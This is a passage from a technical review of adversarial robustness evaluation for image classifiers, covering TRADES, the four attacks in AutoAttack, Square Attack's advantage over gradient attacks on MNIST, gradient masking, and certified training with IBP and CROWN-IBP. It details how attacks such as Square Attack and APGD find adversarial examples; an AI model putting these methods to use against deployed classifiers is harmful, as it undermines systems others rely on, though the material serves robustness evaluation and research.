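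TRADES also did well when attackers could not use its gradients directly. In the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers could see only the class that a network chose for a Tiny ImageNet picture. The TRADES entry came first out of about 2,000 submissions. The average ℓ2 distance to the nearest error that attackers found was 11.41% larger for TRADES than for the runner-up. Masked gradients alone would have helped little there, although attackers can also transfer adversarial examples from other networks.

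Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, conclude that TRADES and PGD adversarial training "do not suffer from masking". Their attack uses a second network, chosen because its gradients seem reliable, to guide the search on the target. They first showed that it could expose masking. A CIFAR-10 network that combined single-step training with heavily smoothed labels (which tell the network to be less than certain of the true class) kept 72.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 29.7% under the guided attack. On TRADES networks trained with ordinary labels, the guided attack did little better than the others:

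| TRADES network | PGD | AutoAttack | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.4 | 53.1 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.9 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 60.9 | 56.8 | 55.0 |

The CIFAR-100 row is compatible with the seed study, although the two seem to contradict each other. A gap of 2.8 points is typical of a regular run, and Naseer and colleagues report only one set of figures for each dataset. Their evidence supports the conclusion that the networks they tested don't mask their gradients, but networks trained with the same recipe can differ too much to extend that conclusion to TRADES as a method.

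Newer results mostly come from settings where instability is rare. *ExGrad* (2026) reports accuracy for TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 at three values of β. At β = 3, average accuracy was 50.23% under PGD and 47.51% under AutoAttack. The gap was 2.72 points, compared with 2.80 at β = 6 and 3.24 at β = 9. Clean accuracy varied more at β = 3 than at the higher values, with a standard deviation of 1.84 points, but the standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.33 points. One collapsed run like the CIFAR-100 example would have produced a much larger spread. These results are consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 is less prone to instability, but they don't test the CIFAR-100 result.

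*SORA* (2026) compares its method with TRADES at β = 6 in all its experiments. This is the value originally recommended for CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues saw few unstable runs with it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness testing, cites Li and colleagues' explanation of the overestimation but doesn't repeat their experiment. The most useful replication would train many CIFAR-100 networks with other architectures, using β = 3 and small batches, and publish the PGD, Square Attack and AutoAttack results for each seed, since an average can hide a few collapsed runs.

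## MNIST models: random search succeeds where gradient attacks fail

Square Attack was the weakest part of AutoAttack on the released TRADES network for CIFAR-10, but it is the strongest on MNIST. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on nine MNIST networks in 2020, this black-box attack, which makes random changes, matched or beat the three attacks that use exact gradients on every network. This is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. On the best-known networks, however, the gap is two points or less, and running the gradient attack a few more times removes more than half of it.

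### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack consists of two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack. None of them requires the evaluator to choose any settings.

APGD differs from ordinary PGD in its step size and in its use of momentum. Each iteration first takes a normal PGD step to a point z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, then mixes that step with the previous move:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 (z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ).

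The step size η starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD may halve it after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, depending on the two tests described for the unstable TRADES runs. At ε = 0.3 the first steps are 0.6 long, enough to move a pixel across its whole permitted range. If the step size is halved at every checkpoint, it is about 0.005 by iteration 94. APGD can therefore search the whole permitted range early in the run and refine the best point found later. On the MNIST network with PGD adversarial training, APGD with five restarts reduced accuracy to 89.40%, while the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD with the same number of iterations reduced it to 90.29%.

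One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, the scale-free loss from the discussion of saturated losses. This loss subtracts the true class's logit from the largest logit among the other classes, then divides the result by the gap between the largest and third-largest of all the logits.

If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. The denominator has to use the third-largest logit, because with the second-largest the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. AutoAttack uses a version aimed at a particular wrong class t,

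−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

and runs it for nine choices of t, which on MNIST covers every wrong digit. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids the same problem when t happens to rank third.

FAB looks for the nearest error by repeatedly treating the boundary between two classes as flat and stepping towards it.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the fourth attack. It uses the network's scores for the classes but no gradients. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

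1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε at random.
2. It takes the side length of a square from a fixed schedule. With AutoAttack's settings, the side on a 28 × 28 MNIST image shrinks from 25 pixels to 3 over 5,000 queries.
3. It places the square at a random position, shifts all the pixels inside it by +2ε or all of them by −2ε, and clips the result to the budget and to the range from 0 to 1.
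4. It runs the network on the new image. If the true class's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Because of the clipping, a shift of 2ε moves a pixel to an edge of its permitted range from any starting value. At ε = 0.3, Square Attack therefore tries only 0 and 0.3 for a black pixel, and only 0.7 and 1 for a white one. It only has to compare two numbers at each step, so it can make progress where the gradient is zero, provided that some of its large changes affect the lead.

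The attack keeps every improvement and builds on it, unlike sampling random points in the budget. Its square changes also help, because convolutional networks apply small square filters, and a solid square fills more of these filters than any other shape with the same number of pixels. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels and gave each its own random sign.

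### Results on MNIST

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. "Reported" is the figure from the paper that proposed each network.

| Training | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 |
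| TRADES | 99.48 | 95.60 | 93.60 | 93.58 | 94.62 | 92.97 |
| IBP | 98.34 | 93.88 | 94.79 | 93.93 | 97.03 | 92.88 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.38 | 96.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 |

Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below the reported figure on all nine networks. It was the strongest single attack on eight of them, and on the ninth both it and the targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy to zero. The three gradient-based attacks added very little to Square Attack's random search. When Croce and Hein counted an image as broken if any of the four attacks broke it, accuracy fell below Square Attack's figure by 0.06 percentage points for PGD training, 0.05 for IBP, 0.01 (one image) for CROWN-IBP and less than 0.2 for TRADES.

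(The paper misprints one result. It lists the reduction for IBP as 2.42 points, but its own figures, 93.88% reported and 92.83% under AutoAttack, differ by 1.05. The 2.42 is the correct value for CROWN-IBP, one row above.)

On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed. Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on 20 of the 25 networks in the main comparison at 8/255, and on the other five the cross-entropy attack was even weaker. The contrast with MNIST is clearest for PGD adversarial training. Square Attack left the CIFAR-10 network with 53.10% accuracy, compared with 44.75% for cross-entropy APGD, while on MNIST Square Attack lowered accuracy by 2.01 points more.

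Few comparable figures have appeared since. RobustBench ranks networks on CIFAR and ImageNet but not on MNIST. The *mnist challenge*, a public leaderboard for white-box attacks on the PGD-trained network, closed to new entries in May 2022.

### Thresholded pixels

MNIST has two features that could give random search an advantage. The first is its large perturbation budget of 0.3. This is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (0.031), and not far from 0.5, where an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey. A gradient describes the loss at one point, so it is likely to be less reliable the further an attack can move from that point. The second feature is that an MNIST image has only 784 values to search over, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

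Nearly all MNIST pixels are also close to black or white. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 barely affects a network's accuracy but makes it resistant to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained an ordinary network on rounded images, with no adversarial training, and attacked it at a budget of 0.3. It kept 64% accuracy under all their ℓ∞ attacks combined, compared with 0% for the same network without rounding and 88% for a PGD-trained network. Most of the rounded network's errors probably came from grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, which a change of 0.3 can push across the 0.5 threshold.

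PGD training produces something similar without being designed to. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the source of the PGD-trained network in the table, reports that only 3 of the 32 filters in the network's first layer were in use. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it processed one pixel at a time and computed ReLU(αx − β), which is zero until the pixel is bright enough. Tramèr and Boneh found that, in the released network, two of the filters switch on above a brightness of 0.3, with slopes of about 0.6 and 1.34, and the third switches on above 0.7, with a slope of about 0.86.

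The thresholds at 0.3 keep an attacker with that budget from switching filters on at black pixels. The attacker also cannot lower white pixels below 0.7, which is the other threshold. This match between thresholds and budget would also explain why the protection ends so abruptly. Schott and colleagues measured a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.34 for the network, just above its training budget of 0.3.

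Thresholds are only part of the defence. When Madry and colleagues built the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image. This is a little surprising, given that rounding works. One difference is that rounding keeps a white pixel at 1 when an attacker lowers it to 0.7, whereas a filter such as ReLU(1.34 (x − 0.3)) passes the change on to the next layer.

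A toy classifier with a single pixel shows what such a filter does to an attack. Suppose that the true class leads its rival by

m(x) = 0.1 − 2 · ReLU(1.34 (x − 0.3)),

and that the network makes an error when m is negative, which happens when x exceeds about 0.337.

If the pixel is black, x = 0 and the lead is 0.1. The slope of the lead is zero because the filter is off. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise x to at most 0.3, where the filter is still off and the lead is still 0.1. No adversarial example exists within that limit, so PGD's failure to find one is the correct result. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise the pixel to 0.34 and cause an error, but PGD starting from the clean image will not find this error because the gradient is zero and the pixel never moves.

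If the pixel is instead dark grey, with x = 0.1, the slope is also zero, so PGD started from the clean image fails. But an adversarial example does exist within the ℓ∞ budget, because the attacker can raise the pixel to 0.4, where the lead is 0.1 − 2 × 0.134 = −0.168. If PGD starts from a random point in the budget, one start in six puts the pixel above 0.3, where the filter is on and the gradient points toward 0.4. Five random starts therefore succeed about 60% of the time. Square Attack sets the pixel to 0 or 0.4 on its first query, so it has an even chance of succeeding immediately.

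Real networks are less extreme than this example. Their other first-layer filters have small weights but still provide some gradient, and an error usually requires changing many pixels. The example explains ℓ2 attacks well. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss of a PGD-trained network towards ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and the loss rose in sharp steps, as thresholds would produce. For ℓ∞, however, they conclude that the loss surface is flat but smooth because most pixels can't cross a threshold, so PGD can optimize over it easily.

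Grey pixels are an exception to that argument and may account for part of Square Attack's lead in ℓ∞, but none of these studies tested this. A direct test would be to round the test images first and see whether the lead disappears. It is also unclear whether the explanation applies to all four networks in the table, because the published inspections cover PGD-trained networks, including some trained on several norms at once, but not TRADES, IBP or CROWN-IBP.

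### Earlier evidence from ℓ2 attacks

Black-box attacks had outperformed gradient attacks on the PGD-trained MNIST network before Square Attack existed, mainly outside the ℓ∞ norm. Madry and colleagues had attacked the network with ℓ2 PGD and concluded that it was also fairly robust to ℓ2 changes, with good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues then attacked the released network with the Boundary Attack. The table gives the median ℓ2 perturbation for each attack and the network's remaining accuracy at a budget of 1.5.

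| ℓ2 attack on the PGD-trained network | Median perturbation | Accuracy at 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (gradient-based) | 9.0 | 91 |
| PGD | 4.8 | 88 |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 3.4 | 88 |
| Transfer from other networks | 3.7 | 94 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.4 | 37 |
| All attacks combined | 1.4 | 35 |

An undefended network had a median ℓ2 perturbation of 1.1 under all ℓ2 attacks combined, so most of the PGD-trained network's apparent ℓ2 robustness came from the failure of the gradient attacks. The PGD-trained network was less robust than the undefended one to attacks that change as few pixels as possible. The Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the network errs and then removes as many as it can, needed a median of 4 pixels to fool the PGD-trained network, compared with 9 for the undefended one.

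As the third row shows, a black-box attack can still fail if it estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. If the outputs do not respond to small changes in the input, the estimate is as uninformative as the exact gradient. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from an image that the network already gets wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) demonstrated this advantage against defensive distillation, a defence that reduced the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the distance at which the Boundary Attack found errors rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 with this defence.

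Schott and colleagues found no such conflict in ℓ∞. Their gradient-based and transfer attacks each left the PGD-trained network with 89% to 93% accuracy, and combining them left 88%. They ran no ℓ∞ attack like the Boundary Attack, but Tramèr and Boneh ran one a year later and found it much weaker than PGD. Until Square Attack, the evidence suggested that this network masked its gradients in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

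Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the ℓ2 comparison with more effort on the gradient side. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6 | 67.4 | 59.8 | 95.9 | 80.1 | 16.7 |
| 2.5 | 69.2 | 51.3 | 36.0 | 94.9 | 32.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 57.6 | 29.8 | 12.7 | 93.8 | 12.5 | 0.6 |

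A hundred random starts improved PGD greatly, but it still did far worse than a single run of Square Attack, by 33.6 points at a budget of 2.5.

SignHunter and Bandits are also black-box attacks, but SignHunter did worse than PGD with one start. SignHunter spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly over the image, so at a budget of 2.5 each of the 784 pixels changes by 2.5/28, or about 0.09, which is far too little to raise a black pixel above a threshold of 0.3. An evaluator who used only SignHunter to check for masking would have seen PGD do better by more than 25 points and concluded that the gradients were not masked.

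### How much the ℓ∞ gap matters

When Square Attack breaks an image that APGD could not, APGD has missed an adversarial example. The table of MNIST results therefore shows that cross-entropy APGD missed adversarial examples for all four networks, including on at least 201 test images for the PGD-trained network. The size of the gap between the attacks depends on how much computation each attack was given as well as on how badly the network masks its gradients, so it does not measure masking alone.

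AutoAttack allowed Square Attack much more computation than cross-entropy APGD. APGD had one run of 100 iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network, while Square Attack had up to 5,000 forward passes. Croce and Hein also ran APGD with five random starts, which is still much less computation than 5,000 forward passes. The gaps below are in percentage points, all measured against the same single run of Square Attack.

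| Training | Cross-entropy, 5 starts (%) | DLR, 5 starts (%) | Gap, cross-entropy, 1 start | Gap, cross-entropy, 5 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 89.40 | 89.75 | 2.01 | 0.84 |
| TRADES | 93.14 | 93.96 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| IBP | 93.81 | 93.84 | 1.91 | 0.93 |
| CROWN-IBP | 94.58 | 94.77 | 1.35 | 0.61 |

Four more starts removed more than half of the gap for every network. Restarts already appeared important in 2017, when Madry and colleagues lowered their network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3% just by going from 40 PGD steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts.

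The DLR column helps to rule out saturation of the cross-entropy loss by large logits. If that had been the cause, switching to the DLR loss would have made the attack much stronger, but with five starts it was slightly weaker on all four networks. The MNIST network by Atzmon and colleagues behaves differently. Cross-entropy APGD left it with 98.79% accuracy even after five starts, while the DLR loss brought this down to 94.54% and Square Attack to 90.86%. More starts barely helped there, which is much stronger evidence that the gradients were the problem.

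The effect of step size weakly suggests that IBP differs from the other methods. With plain PGD and five starts, steps of 2ε worked best on the IBP network, leaving 94.39% accuracy, compared with 94.67% for steps of ε/10. On the PGD-trained and TRADES networks, steps of 2ε were the worst choice by more than a percentage point. Croce and Hein suggest that when very large steps work best, PGD acts as an informed random search on a loss surface poorly suited to gradient-based attacks. The difference on the IBP network is only 28 images, which is too small to establish that this happens there.

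Square Attack can miss adversarial examples too, so the measured gap may also be too small. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times with 20,000 queries per run, up to a million per image. That lowered accuracy to 88.25% on the PGD-trained network and 92.58% on the TRADES network. The best white-box results at the time were 88.13% and 93.33%. With enough work, gradient attacks had therefore done slightly better than random search on the PGD-trained network. That network's gradients make adversarial examples hard to find in ℓ∞, but thorough gradient attacks do not miss a large number of them.

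The MNIST network trained with logit squeezing is a more severe case. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce its accuracy to 5.0%, while one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6%.

A gap of one or two points between attacks can change which network looks more robust when the networks are close. The IBP network looks 1.19 points more robust than the TRADES network under a single run of cross-entropy APGD, but the two are practically tied under Square Attack, where IBP is 0.09 points (nine images) less robust. For CROWN-IBP, the verified lower bound of 93.32% means that no attack could bring accuracy more than 0.65 points below Square Attack's figure.

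## IBP and CROWN-IBP: checking attacks against a proof

For most of the MNIST networks above, nobody knows how many adversarial examples even the best attack has missed. The IBP and CROWN-IBP networks are exceptions because their training makes it possible to prove, for most test images, that no change within the budget causes an error. These proofs limit how much an attack can overestimate a network's robustness.

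### Interval bounds by hand

An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can set each pixel anywhere between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Interval bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and computes a range for each unit that is guaranteed to contain every value the attacker can produce there. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, half its width.

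In a linear layer, z = Wx + b, the centre passes through like an ordinary input. Moving input j by its radius rⱼ changes output i by at most |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ, and in the worst case these changes all add up. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the range. One step is therefore

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,  new range = [ ReLU(μ′ − r′), ReLU(μ′ + r′) ],

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

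This example uses an image with two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.5), and a network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true class has logit h₁ and the other class has logit h₂ + 0.7. On the clean image, the true class leads by 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, the ranges are as follows.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
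| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Lead, h₁ − h₂ − 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

The lower end of the last range is negative, so IBP gives no certificate. This can happen even when no adversarial example exists, as is the case here. The lead is smallest when x₂ = 0.4, where it is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. The IBP bound is too low because it combines the minimum of h₁, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.5, with the maximum of h₂, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.7.

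With a budget of 0.05, h₁ is at least 1.0 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the lead is at least 0.1 and IBP certifies the image. With a budget of ε, the IBP bound on this image's lead is 0.3 − 4ε, and the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify the image only for budgets below 0.075, although the network is robust on it for any budget below 0.15.

The last row of the table bounds the lead directly instead of bounding each logit and subtracting. Gowal and colleagues introduced this refinement because the same hidden unit often feeds several logits. A unit that adds the same amount, between 0 and 0.3, to both logits can't change the lead, but separate bounds on the logits would lower the guaranteed lead by 0.3.

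### Training on the bound

In a network with ordinary training, this pessimism builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless. IBP training changes the weights so that the bounds become tight. Let ẑ(ε) be the worst-case logits, with the true class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. Gowal and colleagues minimise

L = κ · CE(z, y) + (1 − κ) · CE(ẑ(ε), y),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, z is the list of clean logits and κ sets the balance between the terms. In the example with a budget of 0.1, the clean loss is log(1 + e^(−0.3)) = 0.55 and the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(0.1)) = 0.74, so with κ = 1/2 the total is 0.65.

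The worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss under any permitted perturbation. PGD training and TRADES search for harmful perturbations and can miss them, as in the unstable TRADES runs. IBP training doesn't use a search, so a network can't lower its worst-case loss just by making adversarial examples harder to find.

IBP training could still produce misleading gradients as a side effect. A hidden unit whose range lies entirely below zero outputs 0 for every permitted image, so its radius is 0 and it adds no uncertainty to later layers. IBP training can therefore tighten its bounds by switching units off for all permitted images, and no gradient flows through a unit that is off. This follows from the arithmetic, but it isn't an established cause of the gaps between attacks on MNIST.

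Training needs a schedule because the bounds are very loose at the start. Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0, where the two loss terms are equal, and raise it slowly to the training budget. They also lower κ from 1 to 1/2. On MNIST, they train normally for 2,000 updates, raise ε over the next 10,000, and train at the full budget for another 48,000. When they tested the parts of the method separately, they found the gradual increase in ε was necessary.

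The training budget can also be larger than the testing budget. Gowal and colleagues used a budget of 0.4 to train the MNIST network they tested at 0.3, because networks trained with a larger budget generalised better to new images.

Training made the bounds tight. On that network, IBP alone certified 91.79% of the test images at a budget of 0.3, and a solver that needs far more computation certified 91.95%, only 16 more images. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

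### What CROWN-IBP adds

IBP training can still fail early on, while the bounds are loose and the worst-case loss gives the optimiser little useful direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, added a tighter bound for this stage. (The first author is not the Zhang who led the TRADES paper.)

Their method replaces each ReLU that might be on or off with straight lines above and below it. If the unit's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then

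αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. The other unit is always on, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Substituting both gives

lead ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 − 0.7 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.775.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.05. The lead stays positive, so this bound certifies the image at a budget of 0.1, which IBP could not do. Because the bound is a formula in the pixels, x₁ has the same value throughout instead of being 0.5 for one unit and 0.7 for the other.

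This bound comes from an older method, CROWN, which works backwards through the network in this way for every unit in every layer. That is too slow for training large networks, so CROWN-IBP uses IBP to find the ranges l and u and works backwards only once, from the output. Training with CROWN-IBP takes 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP.

The training loss is the same as for IBP, but with a mixture of the two lower bounds on the lead,

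(1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP.

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 while ε rose, so the network finished training on IBP alone. They found that the CROWN-IBP bound was much tighter than the IBP bound at the start of this phase, but that the difference had almost disappeared by the end.

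On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.98%, compared with 91.53% for IBP with the same network architecture and κ schedule. It also made complete failures less common. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained with one of the schedules at 8/255, the worst IBP network had a certified accuracy of 2.07%, and the worst CROWN-IBP network had 23.34%.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

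Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certifies fewer images than IBP on networks trained with IBP, even though CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, of small MNIST networks under three methods. The convex adversarial polytope, like CROWN, is based on straight lines.

| Budget | Convex adversarial polytope | CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.10 | 92.95 | 94.17 |
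| 0.2 | 54.63 | 75.83 | 92.63 |
| 0.3 | 2.23 | 34.74 | 89.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 83.24 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, CROWN alone certifies about a third of the images, while a simpler calculation certifies nearly nine in ten. Weak bounds can therefore understate robustness as badly as weak attacks overstate it. Evaluators can combine several bounding methods, as they can with attacks, because one valid proof is enough to certify an image.

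*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) calls this result surprising. The lower line, αz, may partly explain the result. CROWN sets α to 1 when u is larger than |l|, and the line then falls to l at the left end of the range. In the example, this allows h₂ to be as low as −0.1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. IBP doesn't make this error, which could build up over many layers.

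That explains how IBP can certify more images on some networks, but not why training with it works better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods based on straight lines restrict the weights too much. They measured the size of the weights in one layer of a small MNIST network as the budget rose from 0 to 0.3. When they trained with the convex adversarial polytope, the weights did not grow, and at a budget of about 0.2 they began to shrink as the certified error started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the certified error did not rise much. Small weights tighten the bounds but also make the network less able to separate the classes.

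They also conjecture that IBP is easier to optimise because its training resembles ordinary training of a larger network. The interval calculation is itself a ReLU network of the same depth as the original, with x − ε and x + ε as its inputs.

If restricted weights are the problem, they should do less harm at small budgets, and the results fit this. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Gowal and colleagues certified 91.95% of test images with IBP training and 73.08% with polytope training. The polytope network was smaller, though, because that method didn't scale to their largest architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best published polytope result was 53.89%, compared with 50.02% for IBP.

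Limiting the weights can even help at small budgets. One CROWN-IBP network trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.1 left 0.01% of its training images uncertified, but 5.63% of the test images. Penalizing large weights lowered the test figure to 3.60%.

### Robust accuracy from both sides

Croce and Hein attacked one IBP network and one CROWN-IBP network on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. The proofs guarantee a minimum robust accuracy for each network, and AutoAttack cannot push accuracy below it.

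| | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 98.34 | 98.38 |
| Originally reported accuracy under attack (%) | 93.88 | 96.38 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 92.83 | 93.96 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 91.95 | 93.32 |
| Undecided images out of 10,000 | 88 | 64 |
| Error in the reported figure (points) | 1.05 to 1.93 | 2.42 to 3.06 |

The true robust accuracy of the CROWN-IBP network is therefore between 93.32%, the share of images with a proof of robustness, and 93.96%, the accuracy under AutoAttack. The originally reported 96.38% was between 2.42 and 3.06 points too high.

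The certified figure for this network comes from Croce and Hein. The best network that Zhang and colleagues describe must be a different one, because its figures differ slightly (98.18% clean and 92.98% certified accuracy). The network that Croce and Hein attacked may be one of the trained IBP and CROWN-IBP networks that DeepMind released with a table of their clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. It probably had a training budget of 0.4, because Zhang and colleagues used that budget for their main MNIST results at 0.3.

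The IBP network is easier to trace because its clean and reported accuracies match those in Gowal and colleagues' paper. The original attack used 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts, which was fairly thorough for 2018, but it missed adversarial examples for at least 105 images.

Zhang and colleagues also report certified accuracy and accuracy under 200-step PGD for their own networks. Each entry below gives certified accuracy first and PGD accuracy second, in per cent. All the networks finished training with κ = 1/2.

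| Images and budget | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.25 – 95.76 | 95.87 – 96.19 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.53 – 93.22 | 92.98 – 93.95 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 84.63 – 88.95 | 87.41 – 90.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 41.52 – 49.46 | 49.47 – 59.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.32 – 31.86 | 30.45 – 34.26 |

On the CROWN-IBP network at an MNIST budget of 0.3, PGD could have overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.97 points, so CROWN-IBP training does not always cause large errors in PGD's figures. The 96.38% reported for the other network is probably high in large part because the attack was weak. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, with the DLR loss and five starts, had already lowered that figure to 94.77%.

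The wider gaps are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CROWN-IBP figures are 10.29 points apart, which could mean that PGD missed many adversarial examples, that the bounds are loose, or both. Gowal and colleagues' solver certified almost six points more than IBP at the same budget, so loose bounds probably explain part of the gap.

Certificates can also show which of two networks is more robust. The CROWN-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and none of the other eight MNIST networks that Croce and Hein attacked had more than 92.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, so no future attack can reverse that order at this budget. The IBP and TRADES networks cannot be ranked this way, because the TRADES network's accuracy under AutoAttack, about 92.8%, is above the IBP network's certified 91.95%.

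Getting a certificate lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. The CROWN-IBP network in the last row of the table has a clean accuracy of 54.53% and a robust accuracy of at most 34.26%. The released TRADES network has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and kept 53.08% under AutoAttack at almost the same budget. It has no certificate, but its true robust accuracy would have to be almost 19 points below its AutoAttack result for the CROWN-IBP network to match it. Someone who chose the network with the best certificate would therefore probably choose the less robust one.

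### What a certificate covers

Gradient masking can inflate a certified network's accuracy under attack, but it can't invalidate the certificate, because the interval calculation, unlike the CLEVER score, doesn't rely on gradients.

A certificate is computed for one norm and one budget. The largest change to any pixel can't exceed the ℓ2 or ℓ1 size of the whole change, so a certificate for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 also covers ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes up to 0.3. That is too small to help much on MNIST, where ℓ2 evaluations often use budgets of about 2. The certificate doesn't cover larger ℓ∞ changes either. The certified accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' best MNIST network falls from 92.98% at a budget of 0.3 to 87.41% at 0.4.

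The proofs also apply only to the test images. If new digits come from the same source, 93.32% is a good estimate of the share that would be certified, with a sampling error of about half a point either way because there are 10,000 test images. That error is almost as large as the 0.64-point gap between the certificate and AutoAttack, so closing the gap would do little to improve predictions of performance on new images.

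(A strict proof would also have to allow for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. This matters only for images whose guaranteed lead is extremely close to zero.)

### Searching where gradients fail

The bounds used for certificates can also help find adversarial examples. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses them to choose better starting points for PGD. The bounds enclose the network's output between two parallel linear functions of the image. For example, if the output for a one-pixel image x is between 2x and 2x + 3, both functions have a slope of 2. Unlike the ordinary gradient, this slope describes a whole region.

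The attack works as follows:

1. It draws a small region around the current image and enlarges it until the bounds no longer rule out an error, or until the region reaches half the perturbation budget.
2. It moves the image along the slope of the bounds and clips the result to the budget.
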